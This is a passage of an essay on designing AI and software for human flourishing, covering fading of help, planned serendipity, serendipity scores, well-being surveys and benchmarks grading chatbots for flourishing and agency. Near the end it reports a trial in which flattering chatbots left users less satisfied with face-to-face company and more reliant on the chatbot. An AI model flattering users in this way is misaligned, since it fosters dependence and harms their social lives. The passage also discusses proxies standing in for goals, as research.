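The designs so far treat a beginner and an expert alike. Teachers often reduce their help as a student improves, which researchers call fading. A program teaching fractions might show every step of the first solution and leave out the last step of the next one. It would keep removing steps until the student could solve a whole problem alone, and would restore some if she got stuck. The program has to respond to what she can do unaided, because removing help on a fixed schedule would hold back fast learners and leave slow ones without the help they still need.

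Prieto and Dimitriadis (2026), in *An emancipatory vision for designing (generative) AI for learner flourishing*, argue that educational software should aim for learners to outgrow it as soon as possible. They note that researchers accept fading, the gradual withdrawal of support, as important but have seldom studied or implemented it. Prieto and Dimitriadis report no measurements of their own, so the benefits and drawbacks of fading with chatbots are unknown. One likely drawback is that the company loses a user each time a learner outgrows the software.

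In the fractions experiments, people had full help for eleven or twelve problems and then none, which is almost the opposite of withdrawing help gradually. Adding a third group, whose assistant helped less with each problem, would show how much of the harm comes from the help itself and how much from losing it all at once.

Fading doesn't help the woman with cancer, because she will make her decision only once. Asking her what matters to her before showing her the plan would help more. The second woman answered such a question in only a few minutes, writing that she sang in a choir. But a hospital that required every patient to answer one would have to defend itself against a charge of paternalism.

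## Serendipity and the attempt to plan it

Serendipity may be lost when people learn that it was planned. A hospital, by contrast, can tell a patient why it is asking what matters to her, and the question will work just as well. A man on a train might start talking to a woman about the beekeeping book in her lap and become close friends with her. If he learns five years later that the railway company's booking program read both their profiles, predicted that they would get on, and sold them adjacent seats, the friendship is as good as before, but he can no longer tell people that they met by accident.

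The paradox of planned serendipity is that a designer has to arrange something, but arranging an encounter seems to stop it being an accident. Many organisations still try to plan it. *Intended, afforded, and experienced serendipity* (Smets, 2025) describes public broadcasters that want algorithms to widen what people watch, and online shops that hope chance finds will make customers more satisfied.

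### What the designer plans and what the user meets

Smets distinguishes three senses of serendipity. Intended serendipity is the designer's aim, including who is supposed to benefit and how. Afforded serendipity is the system's capacity to lead to chance finds, which depends on the features the designer chose. Experienced serendipity happens when a user, without planning to, comes across something she finds interesting.

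The term "affordance" comes from the psychology of perception, where it means something an environment offers to a creature with the right abilities. A cat door offers a way into the house to a cat but not to its owner. Similarly, a website can offer chance finds to a visitor with time to browse but not to one in a hurry. Smets therefore says that people can design *for* serendipity but cannot design serendipity itself. A broadcaster can put an unfamiliar documentary on its front page but cannot ensure that a particular viewer will find it interesting.

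She argues that this resolves the paradox because "designing for serendipity" always refers to the intended kind, and a designer may intend something that a user does not plan. Her argument does remove a contradiction. A teacher, for example, can plan a lesson that her pupils don't expect.

But the man on the train always knew that he had not planned the meeting himself. He is bothered that somebody else had. By Smets's definition he experienced serendipity, because he came across an interesting person without planning to, and the model does not address his complaint. It explains how a designer can coherently aim at serendipity, but not whether the user gets an accident or a good imitation of one.

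Smets acknowledges that if serendipity has no single definition and depends on the designer's aims, a company could call almost anything a design for serendipity. Her example is a music service that introduces listeners to artists they were not looking for. Listeners may find this meaningful even if the company only wants them to keep using the service. Smets accepts that her model does not rule out what another researcher, Reviglio, calls "manipulative serendipity". She suggests agreed standards like those engineers have for safety, which also means different things in a car and an oven, but she leaves the content of the standards for serendipity to later work.

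The model is more useful for noticing when a design has gone wrong. One bookshop arranged its stock to help people discover new books, which made it nearly impossible for customers to find a book they already wanted. The customers' experience did not match the owners' intention, and owners who checked only whether people were making discoveries would have missed the problem.

### What people call a lucky find

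In *What Is Serendipity?*, Binst, Michiels and Smets (2025) asked 17 people in Belgium about valuable discoveries they had made through recommender systems, including those of Spotify, Netflix and Instagram. They conclude that people experience serendipity when they unintentionally come across something that feels fortuitous, refreshing and enriching, and that all of these conditions are necessary.

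A discovery feels fortuitous if it was unexpected or hard to find, or if it reveals an interest the person didn't know she had. It can be refreshing because it is new to her, differs from what she usually chooses, or revives an old enthusiasm. It can be enriching because it makes her curious, moves her or solves a problem, as long as it does not also harm her.

One man had been bored with his music for two months and had tried one genre after another. Then an Instagram post by the band Behemoth reminded him that he had not listened to black metal for a while, and he realized that was what he had been missing. A woman who usually watched fantasy series found a documentary about twins at the top of her Netflix screen, and it inspired her to become a vegetarian. Another man liked both *Avatar* and the series *One Piece*, but only the series felt like a lucky find, because he had heard so much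 about *Avatar* that he was going to see it anyway.

In these cases a program had usually picked what people saw, and they knew it. The interviewer had checked that they understood what a recommender system was and explained it if they did not. So at least some people can feel lucky to have come across something even when they know software selected it.

The interviews are weaker evidence that everyone feels this way. Interviewers asked people for examples of good discoveries on these services, so anyone who thinks a recommendation can never be serendipitous had little chance to say so. Binst and colleagues also assumed that a serendipitous find has to be unintentional, so the interviews did not test that condition. Some finds felt random because people could not see why the program had suggested them. Making a service more transparent by explaining every recommendation might therefore take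 away some of the feeling of luck.

### Can anyone aim at wonder?

The philosopher Jon Elster gives the paradox a more general form in *States That Are Essentially By-Products* (1983), a chapter of his book *Sour Grapes*. He argues that some mental and social states can only arise as by-products of actions that people take for other reasons, because trying to produce them prevents them. One of his examples is spontaneity. Someone who resolves to be spontaneous at dinner will keep checking whether he is succeeding, and the checking stops him from being spontaneous.

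Elster describes two mistakes about such states. The moral fallacy is trying to bring one about because it would be good to have. Elster called such attempts "excess of will" in an earlier article. The intellectual fallacy is seeing someone in such a state and concluding that they, or somebody else, must have aimed at it. If wonder and serendipity are by-products in this sense, a project to build them into software commits the moral fallacy, and extra effort will not help.

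Wonder is indeed hard to feel on command. A woman who lies in a field at night and tells herself to be amazed will probably fail, because she is watching her own reactions instead of the stars. But she may have driven two hours from the city in the hope of being amazed, and she can be if she forgets that hope once she looks up. Falling asleep is similar, since trying hard doesn't work but a dark room and an early bedtime help. The woman's plan can succeed even though she cannot pursue wonder while she is feeling it, so wonder is not a by-product in Elster's strict sense, which rules out any successful plan.

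The objection is weaker still when one person tries to produce the state in another. In what Elster calls the core case, a person tries to produce the state in themselves, and the effort often takes up the attention that the state requires. A comedian who works hard at being funny leaves the audience's attention free. An amateur astronomer who shows Saturn to passers-by through a telescope on the pavement is trying to make them wonder, and will succeed with some of them.

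Some states are fragile even when another person produces them. A boy becomes more confident when his teacher praises his drawing, then loses that confidence when he overhears that she praises every drawing to encourage the class. Her plan worked only while he believed she had a different reason for praising his. One way to identify such states is to ask what would happen if the person found out about the plan. Someone who learns that the astronomer showed her Saturn in the hope of amazing her has no reason to be less amazed, because the rings are real, but she would have one if he had stuck a picture inside the telescope.

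So Elster's argument does not rule out designing occasions for wonder for other people. It applies more strongly to serendipity when a person values an encounter partly for the belief that nobody arranged it. The railway company could give the man that belief only by hiding what it had done.

### The party and the library

People can plan a surprise for someone who could not have planned it for themselves. The hosts of a surprise party, for example, plan every detail, including the lie about a quiet dinner for two, and the guest is delighted when she opens the door and discovers the plan.

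A woman who comes home to a surprise party wouldn't say she was lucky to find thirty friends in her kitchen. She is touched because they planned it, and the trouble they took is part of what makes the party worth having. The party is unsought, unexpected and valued, so it meets the usual definition of serendipity, but nobody would call it serendipitous. This suggests that the definition should also require an accident. The example also shows that planning a surprise need not make it worse, if the planners are friends and the secret lasts an hour.

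A well-planned library comes closer to producing real chance finds. *Serendipity in Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm* (Smets, Michiels and colleagues, 2022) lists features that encourage them. People make more chance finds among books that face outwards than among books shelved spine-out. Broad categories such as American literature, a floor plan that is not a strict grid, and books that other visitors have left lying around can also help. Smets and colleagues look for equivalents on a screen, such as cover images, links between items, and lists that mix genres.

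A librarian may choose a book's shelf and turn its cover outwards so that people find books they had not come for. A reader who comes in for a tax guide and leaves with a history of whaling displayed this way has still found it by accident, because the librarian did not plan for that reader to find that book.

Now suppose that she studies his borrowing record, works out that he would enjoy a history of whaling, and leaves it on the table where he always sits. This is a recommendation made to look like an accident. Smets's terms don't distinguish it from the earlier case, because in both the librarian intends serendipity, the library affords it and the reader experiences it. Resolving the paradox requires a further distinction between planning a place where unplanned meetings happen and planning a particular meeting, which is then no longer an accident.

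Recommender systems fall between the two. One of Binst and colleagues' participants heard a run of new wave bands on Spotify, which led him and his friends to a festival in The Hague that they now attend every year. No engineer at Spotify decided that he should hear those bands, and in this the engineers resemble the librarian who arranged the shelves. But he found the bands through a feature that builds a stream of music around a chosen song, so a program selected them to suit a taste he had shown. Whether his discovery was an accident seems to be a matter of degree, since the more reliably a program can predict that someone will love a song, the less luck is involved when they do.

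Giving users some of the work may restore some of the serendipity. Kiddle, Welbers and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Serendipitous News Discovery Experiences by Designing for Navigable Surprise*, argue that people have to work for a serendipitous find without seeking it. Smets mentions Alexander Fleming, whose discovery of penicillin may have owed something to an enzyme he had discovered about ten years earlier. Kiddle and colleagues compare a news reader to the navigator of a ship in fog. She steers by reading one story and swiping past another, and the feed responds immediately, but she cannot see what is coming. If she could choose "politics" or "sport", she would know more about what was coming and have less to discover.

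They model their design on TikTok's feed and acknowledge that it might make readers more passive and more dependent on the algorithm. They did not test it. A reader who swipes also does much less than Fleming did, and it is doubtful that swiping is the kind of work that prepares someone for a discovery.

Evidence that well-planned places produce more chance finds is limited too. In *Exploring Serendipity in Information Seeking for Digital Collections*, Shashwat, Xue and Lee (2026) surveyed 30 people who use online archives and similar collections. Those who thought their collection offered more opportunities for unexpected encounters also reported more serendipity. However, the two sets of questions overlap. One covers unexpected encounters with information, and the other covers coming across useful information without looking for it. People who agree with one will tend to agree with the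 other, whatever the collection is like.

The same survey suggests that serendipity depends partly on the visitor's purpose. People whose searches were sometimes specific and sometimes broad reported more serendipity than people who always arrived with a specific goal. When Shashwat and colleagues asked what was wrong with the collections and how to improve them, only two of sixty answers mentioned anything to do with serendipity.

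### Snow that nobody ordered

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa objects to the attitude behind such planning. In *Control Everything*, D'Ambrosio (2021) reviews Rosa's book *The Uncontrollability of the World*, in which Rosa argues that modern people want to make everything visible, reachable, manageable and useful, and lose "resonance" as a result. Resonance is a relation in which something outside a person touches her, she responds, and both are changed. Nobody can force it or store it for later. Rosa begins with a childhood memory of the first snow of the winter, which arrives like a gift.

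Forecasters can predict snow, and a child who has heard the forecast and waits at the window is no less delighted. So the example depends on nobody being able to order snow, and much less on whether anyone predicted it. For designers, this means that a random step would not supply what Rosa wants. He says that something that speaks to us must have some force of its own, beyond mere contingency. Dice are as uncontrollable as snow, but few people feel that dice speak to them.

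Rosa thinks people can try to create conditions in which something might move them, rather than simply wait. In his view, resonance needs a world that people can reach, and modern life goes wrong when people confuse reaching something with controlling it. A concert ticket puts a symphony within reach, but it cannot guarantee that the slow movement will make anyone cry. The library with its covers facing outwards puts books within reach in the same way. To this extent, Rosa agrees with Smets that a designer can arrange the conditions for an experience but cannot arrange the experience itself.

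Smets and Rosa differ over what the designer should do next. Smets recommends a feedback loop, in which designers compare users' experiences with the intended ones and then adjust the system. Rosa holds that people cannot be open to a part of the world while trying to master it. He would probably object to a company that rearranged its service every week to increase the number of users who felt moved.

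The company's users need not share its attitude, however. A concert promoter may think only about ticket sales while the concert moves half the audience to tears. Rosa's claim is most plausible, and Elster's argument strongest, when the same person is trying both to control an experience and to be open to it. To apply his claim to designers, Rosa would have to show that their attitude spreads to the people they design for.

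Planning for wonder probably does spoil it sometimes. D'Ambrosio describes people who go on a hike expecting the exact feeling they have seen on social media. When it does not come, they conclude that they did not copy the original well enough. An app that promised three moments of wonder a week would encourage its users to keep count, and they would end up like the woman in the field who watches herself instead of the stars. A designer who takes Rosa seriously could still arrange the conditions for wonder but would avoid advertising it.

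Rosa's larger claim, that increasing control is making the world feel silent, is harder to assess. D'Ambrosio thinks it deserves serious consideration but says it lacks full scientific support. Hayden Nesbit, a pastor writing for the Christian magazine Mere Orthodoxy, goes further and argues that attempts to manufacture resonance will stifle it. His main example is *The Truman Show*, a 1998 film about a man whose whole town is the set of a television show, full of actors. The example proves less than he wants, because the actors also lie to Truman and the director frightens him out of leaving, which would make most people miserable even in an unplanned town.

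### How to score a surprise

Researchers who build recommender systems often want a measure of serendipity that they can compute from stored data. Binst and colleagues report that researchers most often define serendipity as a combination of relevance, novelty and unexpectedness, but measure these parts in different ways. An item may count as unexpected because it is unpopular, because it differs from the user's past choices, or because a primitive recommender would not have suggested it.

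A simple score of the last type divides the number of recommended items that are both relevant and unexpected by the total number recommended. Suppose a service recommends ten films to a woman, and her records suggest that six are relevant to her. A simple baseline program would have recommended three of those six anyway, so only the other three count as unexpected, and the score is 3/10, or 0.3.

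The score depends heavily on the baseline. The same ten films shown to the woman would have scored 0.5 against a weaker program that suggested only one of the six, and 0.1 against a better program that suggested five. So scores from studies with different baselines cannot be compared directly.

Relevance causes a different problem. Researchers typically call an item relevant when it resembles the user's past choices, and some call it unexpected when it does not. Suppose similarity runs from 0 to 1, and an item must be above 0.5 to be relevant and below 0.7 to be unexpected. Only items between 0.5 and 0.7 are both, so the score rewards films that are a little different from the user's usual ones. The documentary about twins would probably have failed this test, because the woman who found it normally watched fantasy. She was interested in twins because she had studied psychology, which her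 viewing history might well not show.

The baseline also does not represent what the user expects. Of the three films that count towards the 0.3, one might be a film that a colleague has been telling her to watch for weeks. She might enjoy another and forget it by morning, while the third changes how she thinks about her father. Each adds 0.1 to the score. One of the films that the baseline would also have suggested might be one she loved at fifteen and had not thought of since, which Binst and colleagues call "taste reincarnation" and count as a form of serendipity. She would then consider two of the ten films lucky finds, but the score counts only one of them.

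Binst and colleagues cite research by Kotkov and colleagues, which found that items meeting the standard definition of serendipity differed considerably from those that users themselves called serendipitous. A developer who trained a system to raise a serendipity score would also face the familiar risk that a proxy stops reflecting what it was meant to measure once a system optimises it.

Smets and colleagues object to any score based only on the list of recommendations. Such a score would be the same for every layout, but whether someone notices an unfamiliar film can depend on its picture, its position on the page or a line explaining why it is there. They cite research suggesting that such features affect a recommender's success more than changes to the algorithm do, and they propose an experiment to test which features lead to serendipitous encounters.

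### What a trial can tell

A live trial replaces the score with real behaviour, but behaviour can be hard to interpret. Su and colleagues report flat or lower engagement in ordinary trials of exploration, which doesn't show that people disliked what they found. A man might enjoy a video about boatbuilding and stop watching to go out to his shed. Higher engagement would be just as ambiguous, because people may keep scrolling when good finds are rare. In Smets's terms, the increase in the stock of content that Su and colleagues traced is a change in afforded serendipity.

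Simulated users, like those in *Exploration on Demand*, are even further from the experience of serendipity, and their choices don't measure satisfaction or engagement. A language model may detect that a film differs from the others in a viewer's history, but it cannot predict that the film will remind her of being fifteen unless someone has recorded that she saw it at that age.

Binst and colleagues mention research linking serendipity to greater satisfaction, but warn that inconsistent measures make such findings hard to combine. Smets writes that a service may show people a wider range of items without giving them finds that feel lucky, and that people may have such finds even when the range has not widened.

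The obvious alternative is to ask people. The interviews suggest asking whether the person was looking for the item, whether she would have found it anyway, and whether it did her any good. Timing also matters. One man interviewed bought moccasins mainly because they were on sale, after the clothing site Zalando recommended them. They were not his style, and he would never have looked for them. He came to like them only gradually, so a survey on the day they arrived might have recorded only that he got a good discount.

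## Measuring these goods in quality-of-life metrics

A researcher can find out whether a man is glad he bought his moccasins by asking him a few months later. Asking about a whole life in a few minutes is harder. Designers of well-being surveys have to choose which parts of life to include, and if they leave out curiosity, a country could become less curious without its score changing.

*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of more than 200,000 people in 22 countries, planned to be repeated every year for five years. Its core is an index of 12 questions, which people answer on a scale from 0 to 10. They rate how satisfied and how happy they are, their physical and mental health, how worthwhile the things they do feel, and whether they understand their purpose in life. They also rate whether they promote good even in difficult situations,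 whether they can give up happiness now for more later, how content they are with their relationships, and whether those relationships are as satisfying as they would like. The last two questions cover how often they worry about monthly expenses and about safety, food or housing.

None of the 12 questions mentions curiosity, wonder, novelty, creativity or time to think. The index can pick up some of the benefit indirectly, since a woman who takes up astronomy may feel that what she does is more worthwhile. But wonder could also lower the index. The idea of other inhabited worlds terrified Fontenelle's marquise, and that night she might have been less sure that she understood her purpose in life.

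The full questionnaire is much longer, with items added from many other measures of well-being, though *Architecture of the Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele et al.) says that every measure of flourishing is partial. *A cross-sectional analysis of male versus female flourishing among 202,898 participants* (Lomas, Padgett and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 outcomes from the questionnaire. These include peace, balance, freedom, gratitude and loneliness, but none has a name that refers to curiosity, wonder, novelty or creativity. About 37% of people said they had had a religious experience, and some of those experiences probably involved awe, but someone who felt awe at a microscope would have nowhere to report it. Anyone can download the first two years of data, according to Baylor University's *Waves 1 and 2 of the Global Flourishing Study Are Now Open*, but further analysis can't make up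 for the missing questions.

Some researchers now apply similar methods to AI. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) grades chatbots' answers on how well they support flourishing. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) grades chatbots' answers on how well they support human agency, a person's capacity to shape their future by acting. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes measuring what happens to people and their surroundings when an organisation adopts an AI system.

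| Instrument | What receives the score | What it covers | Closest items to curiosity, wonder, creativity or time to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short index, VanderWeele and colleagues | People | Happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships, finances | None |
| 73 survey outcomes, Lomas and colleagues | People | The same areas, plus community, religion, work and family | Peace, balance, freedom, prayer or meditation, religious experience |
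| Flourishing AI Benchmark, Hilliard and colleagues | AI models' answers | The areas in the short index, plus faith | One check on whether an answer fosters discussion or introspection |
| HumanAgencyBench, Sturgeon and colleagues | AI models' answers | Six behaviours that support a user's agency | Encouraging learning; leaving important decisions to the user |
| Flourishing Metrics, Ruan and colleagues | People, organisations, communities and the environment | Physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being | Contemplative practice; connection to nature |

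Ruan and colleagues mention creativity in their opening account of flourishing, but their table of suggested indicators has no measure of it. They offer the table as a starting point and expect others to add to it.

### Questions that would come closer

Psychologists have written questionnaires about curiosity and about awe. Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate argue for a third kind of good life, besides the happy and the meaningful. They call it psychologically rich, meaning full of varied and interesting experiences that change how a person sees things.

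Suppose two retired men both give 8 for life satisfaction and 8 for how worthwhile their days feel. One has tended the same allotment for forty years, while the other has lived in four countries, changed his religion and lost most of his savings on a theatre. The short index might show that the second man worries more about money, but it would miss most of the difference between their lives.

A new scale is useful only if it captures something the existing questions miss. Researchers often test this by checking whether it improves a prediction. If happiness and meaning explained 40% of the variation in some outcome, and adding richness raised that to 41%, many researchers would leave richness out. But the choice of outcome can decide the result in advance. If the outcome is happiness, every rich but unhappy life counts against the scale, although Oishi and Westgate argue that such a life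 can still be good. A fairer test would follow people through an experience that should make their lives richer, such as a year abroad, and check whether their richness scores rose more than their happiness scores.

Standard checks of reliability can also count against a question about curiosity. One of the most common is Cronbach's alpha, which gets closer to 1 as people's answers to different questions agree more closely. For the 12-question index, it was 0.91 in the United States and 0.77 in Kenya. If *k* questions have an average correlation of *r* with one another, the standardised version of alpha is *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), so the US figure corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.46. If a thirteenth question, about curiosity, had a correlation of only 0.1 with each of the others, alpha would fall to about 0.90. A survey writer who relied on alpha alone would therefore drop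 the curiosity question, even though it would add the most information not captured by the other questions.

Another approach is to write the questions with the people who will answer them. *Designing Positive AI* (van der Maden, 2024) describes a well-being survey that students and staff helped to design at Delft University of Technology during the COVID-19 pandemic. The project had 20,311 participants over two years. In one experiment with 1,719 people, the local questionnaire compared favourably with a globally validated one and with one made for that type of setting. A survey like this could reveal that students miss having time to read things that no course requires, but the university could not easily compare its results with anyone else's.

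### What an average leaves out

Suppose someone scores 80 out of 100 in seven areas of life and 20 for curiosity. The arithmetic mean of the eight scores is 72.5, and the geometric mean (the eighth root of their product) is about 67. If nobody asks about curiosity, both means are 80. Leaving curiosity out therefore raises the arithmetic mean by 7.5 points and the geometric mean by almost 13, whereas the choice of mean changes the result by about 5 points when curiosity is included.

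The choice of mean also affects how much an improvement raises the score. Raising curiosity from 20 to 40 adds 2.5 points to the arithmetic mean, as does raising one of the other areas from 80 to 100. The first improvement adds about 6 points to the geometric mean, and the second adds about 2. Anyone trying to raise a geometric mean therefore has a reason to work on the weakest area, if the metric includes it.

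But a geometric mean also assumes that a good life needs some of everything. If the eighth score measured wonder instead, the happy, skilled nurse who almost never feels any would drop from 80 to 67, though her life seems to be going well. A low score in one area may reflect a serious lack or just temperament, and we can't use a formula to determine which.

Averages also hide differences on the questions they include. Lomas and colleagues report almost identical averages for men (7.45) and women (7.43) on the ten non-financial questions. Yet women rated themselves higher than men for gratitude (7.96 compared with 7.72) and lower for physical health (7.09 compared with 7.34). On a separate question, 47% of women and 40% of men reported pain.

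### Grading answers for flourishing

Hilliard and colleagues built their benchmark for Gloo, a technology company that serves organisations committed to human flourishing. They used the six areas of the short index and added faith, citing research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. VanderWeele himself treats religious community as a route to flourishing rather than one of its main components.

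Twenty-eight language models answered 1,229 questions across seven areas. About 69% of the questions have a correct answer, such as which hormone is thought to link obesity with endometrial cancer. The rest call for advice, such as "How can I tell if I am isolating myself too much?" Language models acting as experts in each area judged the advice using 25 weighted yes-or-no checks. A model's score for an area is the geometric mean of three numbers: its share of correct answers, its average for advice in that area, and its average for advice in other areas that touches on that one. Its overall score is the geometric mean of its seven area scores.

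The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 72, and none of the 28 models reached the target of 90. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the method now matters more than the ranking. The choice of areas has a large effect on the overall score. Without faith, where o3 scored 43, its overall score would have been 78.

Only one check comes close to measuring curiosity or deliberation. It rewards an answer that fosters further discussion or introspection, and it has a weight of 1, compared with 5 for agreeing with at least three-quarters of an area's principles. Other checks could discourage them, because an answer earns points for being persuasive and for strongly encouraging the user to act in line with the area. If the singer with throat cancer asked for advice, a model could earn those points by urging her towards the treatment with the best chance of survival, without first asking what her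 voice meant to her.

The scoring also has technical problems. The positive weights in the published list add up to 30.25, but the conversion to a 100-point scale assumes a maximum of 32.5, so perfect advice would score only about 93, barely above the target. Models averaged 32% on the moral questions that have correct answers but 87% on their advice about character, so it is unclear what the combined character score means. Each model took the test once, and Hilliard and colleagues have not yet compared their automated judges with human experts.

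The benchmark measures what a model writes. An answer that recommends calling an old friend earns the same points whether or not the user makes the call. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that researchers would have to follow people over time to learn whether such advice helps them flourish.

### Grading answers for agency

Sturgeon and colleagues test behaviour that is closer to deliberation. They had a language model write 500 requests for each of six behaviours, sent the requests to 25 assistants, and had another model grade the replies. Each reply starts with ten points and loses points for each fault. In the tests of whether assistants encourage learning, a reply loses seven points for giving the final answer and four for asking no guiding questions.

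On average, the assistants scored 33.5% for encouraging learning and 39.2% for leaving important decisions to the user. The typical reply to someone facing a major decision expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action. The assistants scored lowest on asking clarifying questions, with an average of 24.2%, although several of the newest models scored above 60%.

The learning tests are easier than they sound because the simulated student asks for guidance without a direct answer. A high score shows that an assistant can follow that request, but not what it would do for the many people who just ask for the solution, as most did in the fractions experiment.

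Another group of tests checks whether assistants respect unusual values. For example, a simulated user might care a great deal about palindromes and have to choose between them and money. Anthropic's models did best across the six behaviours overall but worst on this one, with 25.1%. This matters to anyone who hopes software will accommodate eccentric enthusiasms. However, a person who really loves palindromes might explain that passion better than a simulated user does.

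People also disagree about what supports agency. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate 900 of the replies and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The grading model's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58, while a typical person's agreement with the average of the other raters was 0.32. The model therefore seems at least as consistent as one paid rater, but people agree so little that it is hard to say what the correct score would be.

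The benchmark can still show that a product has changed. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for not agreeing to act as a user's partner or professional adviser, while its Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Someone who relies on a chatbot for company might want to know about this change, even though the scores don't show whether it made anyone lonelier.

### Measuring what happens to people

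Ruan and colleagues want to compare people's lives before and after an organisation adopts AI. They combine survey answers with records such as sickness absence, then divide the change in flourishing by the resources spent. They call the result the Return on Flourishing. If flourishing rises by 2 points and the project costs £100,000, the return is 0.02 points per £1,000.

Ruan and colleagues' basic formula subtracts the earlier score from the later one, which can mislead. Suppose staff scores at a call centre rise from 70 to 71 after a chatbot arrives, while scores at a similar centre without one rise from 70 to 73. The formula gives a positive return, but the first group might have scored 2 points higher without the chatbot. Ruan and colleagues say elsewhere that evaluators should compare the result with what would have happened otherwise, and they suggest introducing a system in some departments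 first and using the rest as a comparison.

A ratio can also favour small projects. A £10,000 course that adds 1 point returns twice as much per pound as a £100,000 redesign of people's jobs that adds 5, though the staff might reasonably prefer the redesign.

They guard against misleading totals mainly by adding conditions. For example, a project should pass only if no important area falls below an agreed threshold and no affected group suffers an unacceptable loss. They imagine a company where AI raises output by 15% and cuts errors by 12%, but workers lose autonomy and find less meaning in their work. The company would have to redesign the project even if the total were high. The person in the averaging example, whose curiosity scored 20, would trigger the same rule if the threshold were 50. But curiosity is not one of their six areas, so a company could meet every condition even if its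 staff stopped asking questions.

Nobody has yet tried the framework in a real organisation, and Ruan and colleagues have not settled the weights. They do describe a trial by other researchers that measured changes in people. For three weeks, participants used chatbots that flattered them to varying degrees. Those with more flattering ones ended up less satisfied with face-to-face company and more likely to return to the chatbot. A grader who looked only at the chatbots' replies could have noticed the flattery but not its effect on participants' social lives. A similar trial could test whether an assistant changes how often people look into things nobody asked them about.

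### Getting used to less

Asking people about their lives doesn't always reveal a loss, because people adjust. At 30, a man reads magazines about sailing, archaeology and jazz. By 60, he watches only football highlights and has forgotten what he liked about the magazines. He rates his life satisfaction as 8 at both ages. Following the same people for years, as VanderWeele and colleagues plan to do, would not reveal his loss, because his expectations shrank along with his interests.

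He may not have lost anything. People often try many things when they are young and keep the ones they like best. To find out whether that happened here, a researcher could ask about events instead of satisfaction, such as when he last learned something that changed his mind. He could be unable to remember without being unhappy about it. She could also put an archaeology magazine in front of him and see whether he picks it up. Neither test would settle whether he is worse off, but each would give her information that his satisfaction rating of 8 does not.

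Differences in how people use a scale cause another problem. On the ten questions that leave out finances, the average was 8.47 in Indonesia and 5.93 in Japan. Some of that gap may reflect how people live, and some may reflect how willing they are to rate their lives highly. The answers from Hong Kong are also hard to interpret. Alpha there was 0.96, so people who gave a high number on one question tended to give high numbers on the others. Health, friendship and purpose may go together in Hong Kong, or many people may have chosen a number early and stayed close to it.

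*Human Flourishing in Cross Cultural Settings* (Wȩziak-Białowolska, McNeely and VanderWeele, 2019) examined the index in the United States, China, Sri Lanka, Cambodia and Mexico. Such studies can check whether the questions fit together in each country, but further evidence is needed to show that a 7 in Mexico means the same as a 7 in China. Groups within a country may also answer differently. Lomas and colleagues point out that norms of toughness may lead some men to hide strong feelings in a survey, which could greatly affect their answers to a question about awe. Comparing a country with its own earlier results avoids some of these difficulties, as long as people's answering habits stay the same.

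### When people adopt the score

A woman goes to the marshes on Sundays because she likes watching birds. She downloads an app that gives her a weekly "wonder score" based on how many new species she records. After a few months she drives between reserves to add to her list, and she no longer stops to watch the heron she used to spend an hour with. She tells people her score when they ask how her birdwatching is going.

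The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this "value capture". A person starts with a rich value that is hard to put into words, meets a simple score that stands for it, and comes to care about the score instead. The woman's own aims have changed, which makes her case different from that of a machine pursuing a bad proxy. This change also makes the harm hard to detect with a survey, because she may truthfully report that she is satisfied with her birdwatching, which is going very well by the standard she now uses.

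Any measure of curiosity, wonder or agency could have this effect. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat their scores as targets, and describe their benchmark as a diagnostic tool, not a ranking. Developers may give this warning little weight if they can advertise a first-place score.

The usual reply is that people ignore what they do not measure. The commuter's lost meeting is not recorded in any log, so no engineer will ever receive a complaint about it. Ruan and colleagues similarly argue for including relational and spiritual well-being, because they expect organisations to neglect both unless somebody makes them explicit. An official with a fixed budget can easily cut a library's opening hours if her accounts show the savings but not the readers' loss.

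This is a good reason to measure, but it doesn't require giving everyone a score. A government could learn whether fewer people have time to follow an interest by surveying a random sample of 1,000 people, which is enough to estimate a percentage to within about three points. Nobody in the sample would need to see a personal result.

The official may still start to fund whatever improves the percentage. One precaution is to include questions without numerical answers, such as what people last discovered without looking for it, and have her read a few hundred of the replies. She might learn that a retired bus driver has spent the summer identifying moths by torchlight. She could not put that in her accounts, and she would still need the percentage to tell whether he was unusual.

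## Stating the goal to a machine

An official who reads about the retired bus driver and his moths can decide what his summer was worth, but a machine can only act on a goal that somebody has put into a usable form. Putting a goal into that form is called specification. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that a model cannot distinguish a proxy from the task it approximates, so in practice the proxy is its objective. If nobody mentions wonder or variety, neither affects what the machine does. Mentioning them causes a different problem, because the machine then pursues the description it was given instead of wonder or variety themselves.

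### Exploring only while it pays

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) that people want a steady supply of new experiences for its own sake. Evolution may have given us boredom because exploring was useful, but we now value novelty apart from its uses, much as people enjoy sex while using birth control. If designers left this desire out of a machine built to make paperclips, it would look for better methods only while searching was useful, then use the best one over and over.

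A small calculation shows how soon searching for better options can stop being worthwhile. Suppose a machine picks one option per round to maximize its total reward. Each option has a fixed reward, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and revealed the first time the machine picks it. The best option found so far gives a reward of *a*, and *n* rounds remain, including this one.

A new option yields 0.5 on average, so trying one has an expected loss of *a* − 0.5 in this round. It beats the old option with probability 1 − *a*, and when it does, it is better by (1 − *a*)/2 on average. The expected gain in each of the *n* − 1 later rounds is therefore (1 − *a*)²/2. One more trial is worthwhile if (*n* − 1)(1 − *a*)²/2 is greater than *a* − 0.5.

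If the known option is worth 0.6, a trial lowers the expected payoff of the current round by 0.1 and raises that of each later round by 0.08, so it is worthwhile if at least three rounds remain, including the current one. If the known option is worth 0.95, the loss is 0.45 and the gain per later round is only 0.00125. The machine would break even after 360 later rounds, so at least 362 rounds must remain for a trial to be worthwhile. The chance to make further trials does not change these thresholds, because each trial uses up a round and cannot lower the best known payoff.

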